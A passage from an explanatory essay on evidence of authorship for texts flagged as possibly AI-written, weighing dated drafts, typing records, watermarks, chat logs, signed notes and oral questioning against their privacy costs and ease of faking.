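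Drafts deserve more weight than they seem to have had in Mertens's case, but how much depends on what they contain. A series in which characters change, scenes move and mistakes disappear shows a book developing, but a person can also ask a model for eleven successively better drafts. Dates help to exclude versions made up after the accusation. A tool can hash each draft and have a third party record the hash with the time. This shows that the draft existed by then, but not where its words came from.

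New products such as Workings, Blindproof and Human Ink promise a fuller history of how a text was written. According to 凤凰网科技, tools of this kind record an author's typing and changes to the document, and some add hashes and timestamps. Max Spero of Pangram pointed out that a person can still retype AI text word for word or use a program that imitates typing. An honest writer's record may also have gaps, because many writers move between documents or dictate ideas into a phone.

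A watermark could partly close Spero's loophole. Retyping a text doesn't remove its mark, because detection depends only on the words. If a typing record showed a student slowly producing 3,000 words, and those words carried a strong watermark, the examiner would know that the record didn't fully show how the text was produced. The student might have copied from another window, or from a model's translation of her own draft.

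Dated drafts can help show whether AI composed a flagged essay. In the example of 1,000 essays, AI had composed 17% of those the detector flagged. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of the flagged students who wrote their own text can produce a convincing early draft, and 10% of those who let AI compose the essay can fake one. AI would then have composed only about 2.5% of the flagged essays with a draft, but 48% of those without one. A missing draft therefore makes AI authorship much more likely but doesn't prove it. Drafts quickly become weaker evidence as they get easier to fake. If half of the flagged students who let AI compose the essay could fake one, AI would have composed about 11% of the flagged essays with a draft.

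More detailed records of the writing process intrude more on privacy. A few saved versions reveal abandoned arguments and clumsy sentences. A complete typing record can also reveal when someone works, how often she pauses and what she deletes. A student with a disability or a novelist writing about a relative may have good reasons to keep such details from an examiner or a publisher. If a university wants drafts, asking for two or three dated versions would intrude far less than recording every keystroke.

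### Logs and signed notes

Unlike a draft, a chat history can show what the person gave the model and what the model returned. For the historian with the translated thesis, it might contain the German chapters, her request for a translation and Claude's English text.

But a person can choose which conversation to share. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, Kumar (2026) describes a student who denied cheating and sent a link to a ChatGPT conversation as proof. The conversation contained a first draft that closely matched the submitted essay, so ChatGPT appeared to have acted only as a tutor. However, the student had started the conversation after Kumar's accusation, according to the log, and Pangram rated the "first draft" as 100% AI. The timing is stronger evidence than the rating because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

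A log held by the AI company would be harder to tamper with than a screenshot, but it would not include conversations on another account or with another company's model. A student could have one model write an essay, paste it into a second as her own draft, and then truthfully show that the second had only corrected the grammar. The output logs that the EU Code allows also don't include the user's draft.

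Using company logs also intrudes the most on privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and work. In the copyright litigation between publishers and OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. Techdirt objected that the users had no say, and doubted that removing their names would protect them. Searching one accused student's account would expose fewer people, but it could expose far more than the essay. Letting the student export the relevant conversation would be less intrusive, but she would choose what to export.

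The signed notes that the EU Code encourages could be a compromise. A valid signature shows that the note came from the company and that nobody has altered it. An examiner could learn from the note that Claude had translated a thesis, without having to read the conversation.

However, such a note describes only one step. If a model wrote an essay and a second system proofread it, the second system's note could accurately read "proofread". The note also disappears when someone copies the text into a new file, so its absence means little. It reveals less than a log, but it can still show that a writer needed help with her English.

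Writers can also keep a record themselves. Kerstin Cable, in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, lists ten steps behind an article for the University of Kent. Cable wrote a first draft by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe photographs of it without changing the wording, approved its copy-edits one at a time and pasted in the occasional sentence that it had improved. A human colleague also read the text. The article includes a picture of the handwritten notes. A reader can learn much more about Cable's contribution from this record than from any detection score, and it intrudes little on privacy because the writer decides what to reveal. However, a dishonest writer could publish an equally detailed list.

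### Asking the writer

Oral questioning tests whether the person understands the work now, which none of these records can show. An examiner could ask the historian why she trusted one set of price records over another, or what evidence would have changed her conclusion. She could answer in German if her English is weak. Good answers would support her claim to the research even though Claude chose the English words.

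The answers are weaker evidence of how the text was produced. A student can study an AI essay until she can defend every point, and a student who wrote her own may forget details or freeze in front of a panel. A novelist can know her characters well even if a model wrote the dialogue. Questions about early choices, such as why a scene moved between the second and third drafts, may help more, because the examiner can compare the answers with dated drafts.

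Universities can plan for such questions before any suspicion arises. Bassett describes a proposal from Australia's higher education regulator for every subject to include at least one "secure" task, such as an oral presentation, supervised classwork or a practical demonstration, with an identity check. In-person tasks don't work for students who study entirely online. Universities could question them by video, but recording the sessions and checking identities would capture the students' faces, voices and perhaps homes.

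If all students answer questions about their work as part of the course, nobody has to treat a watermark as an accusation. A student who used Claude to put her argument into English can still explain it. Being unable to explain the argument is a problem whether or not the detector finds a watermark.
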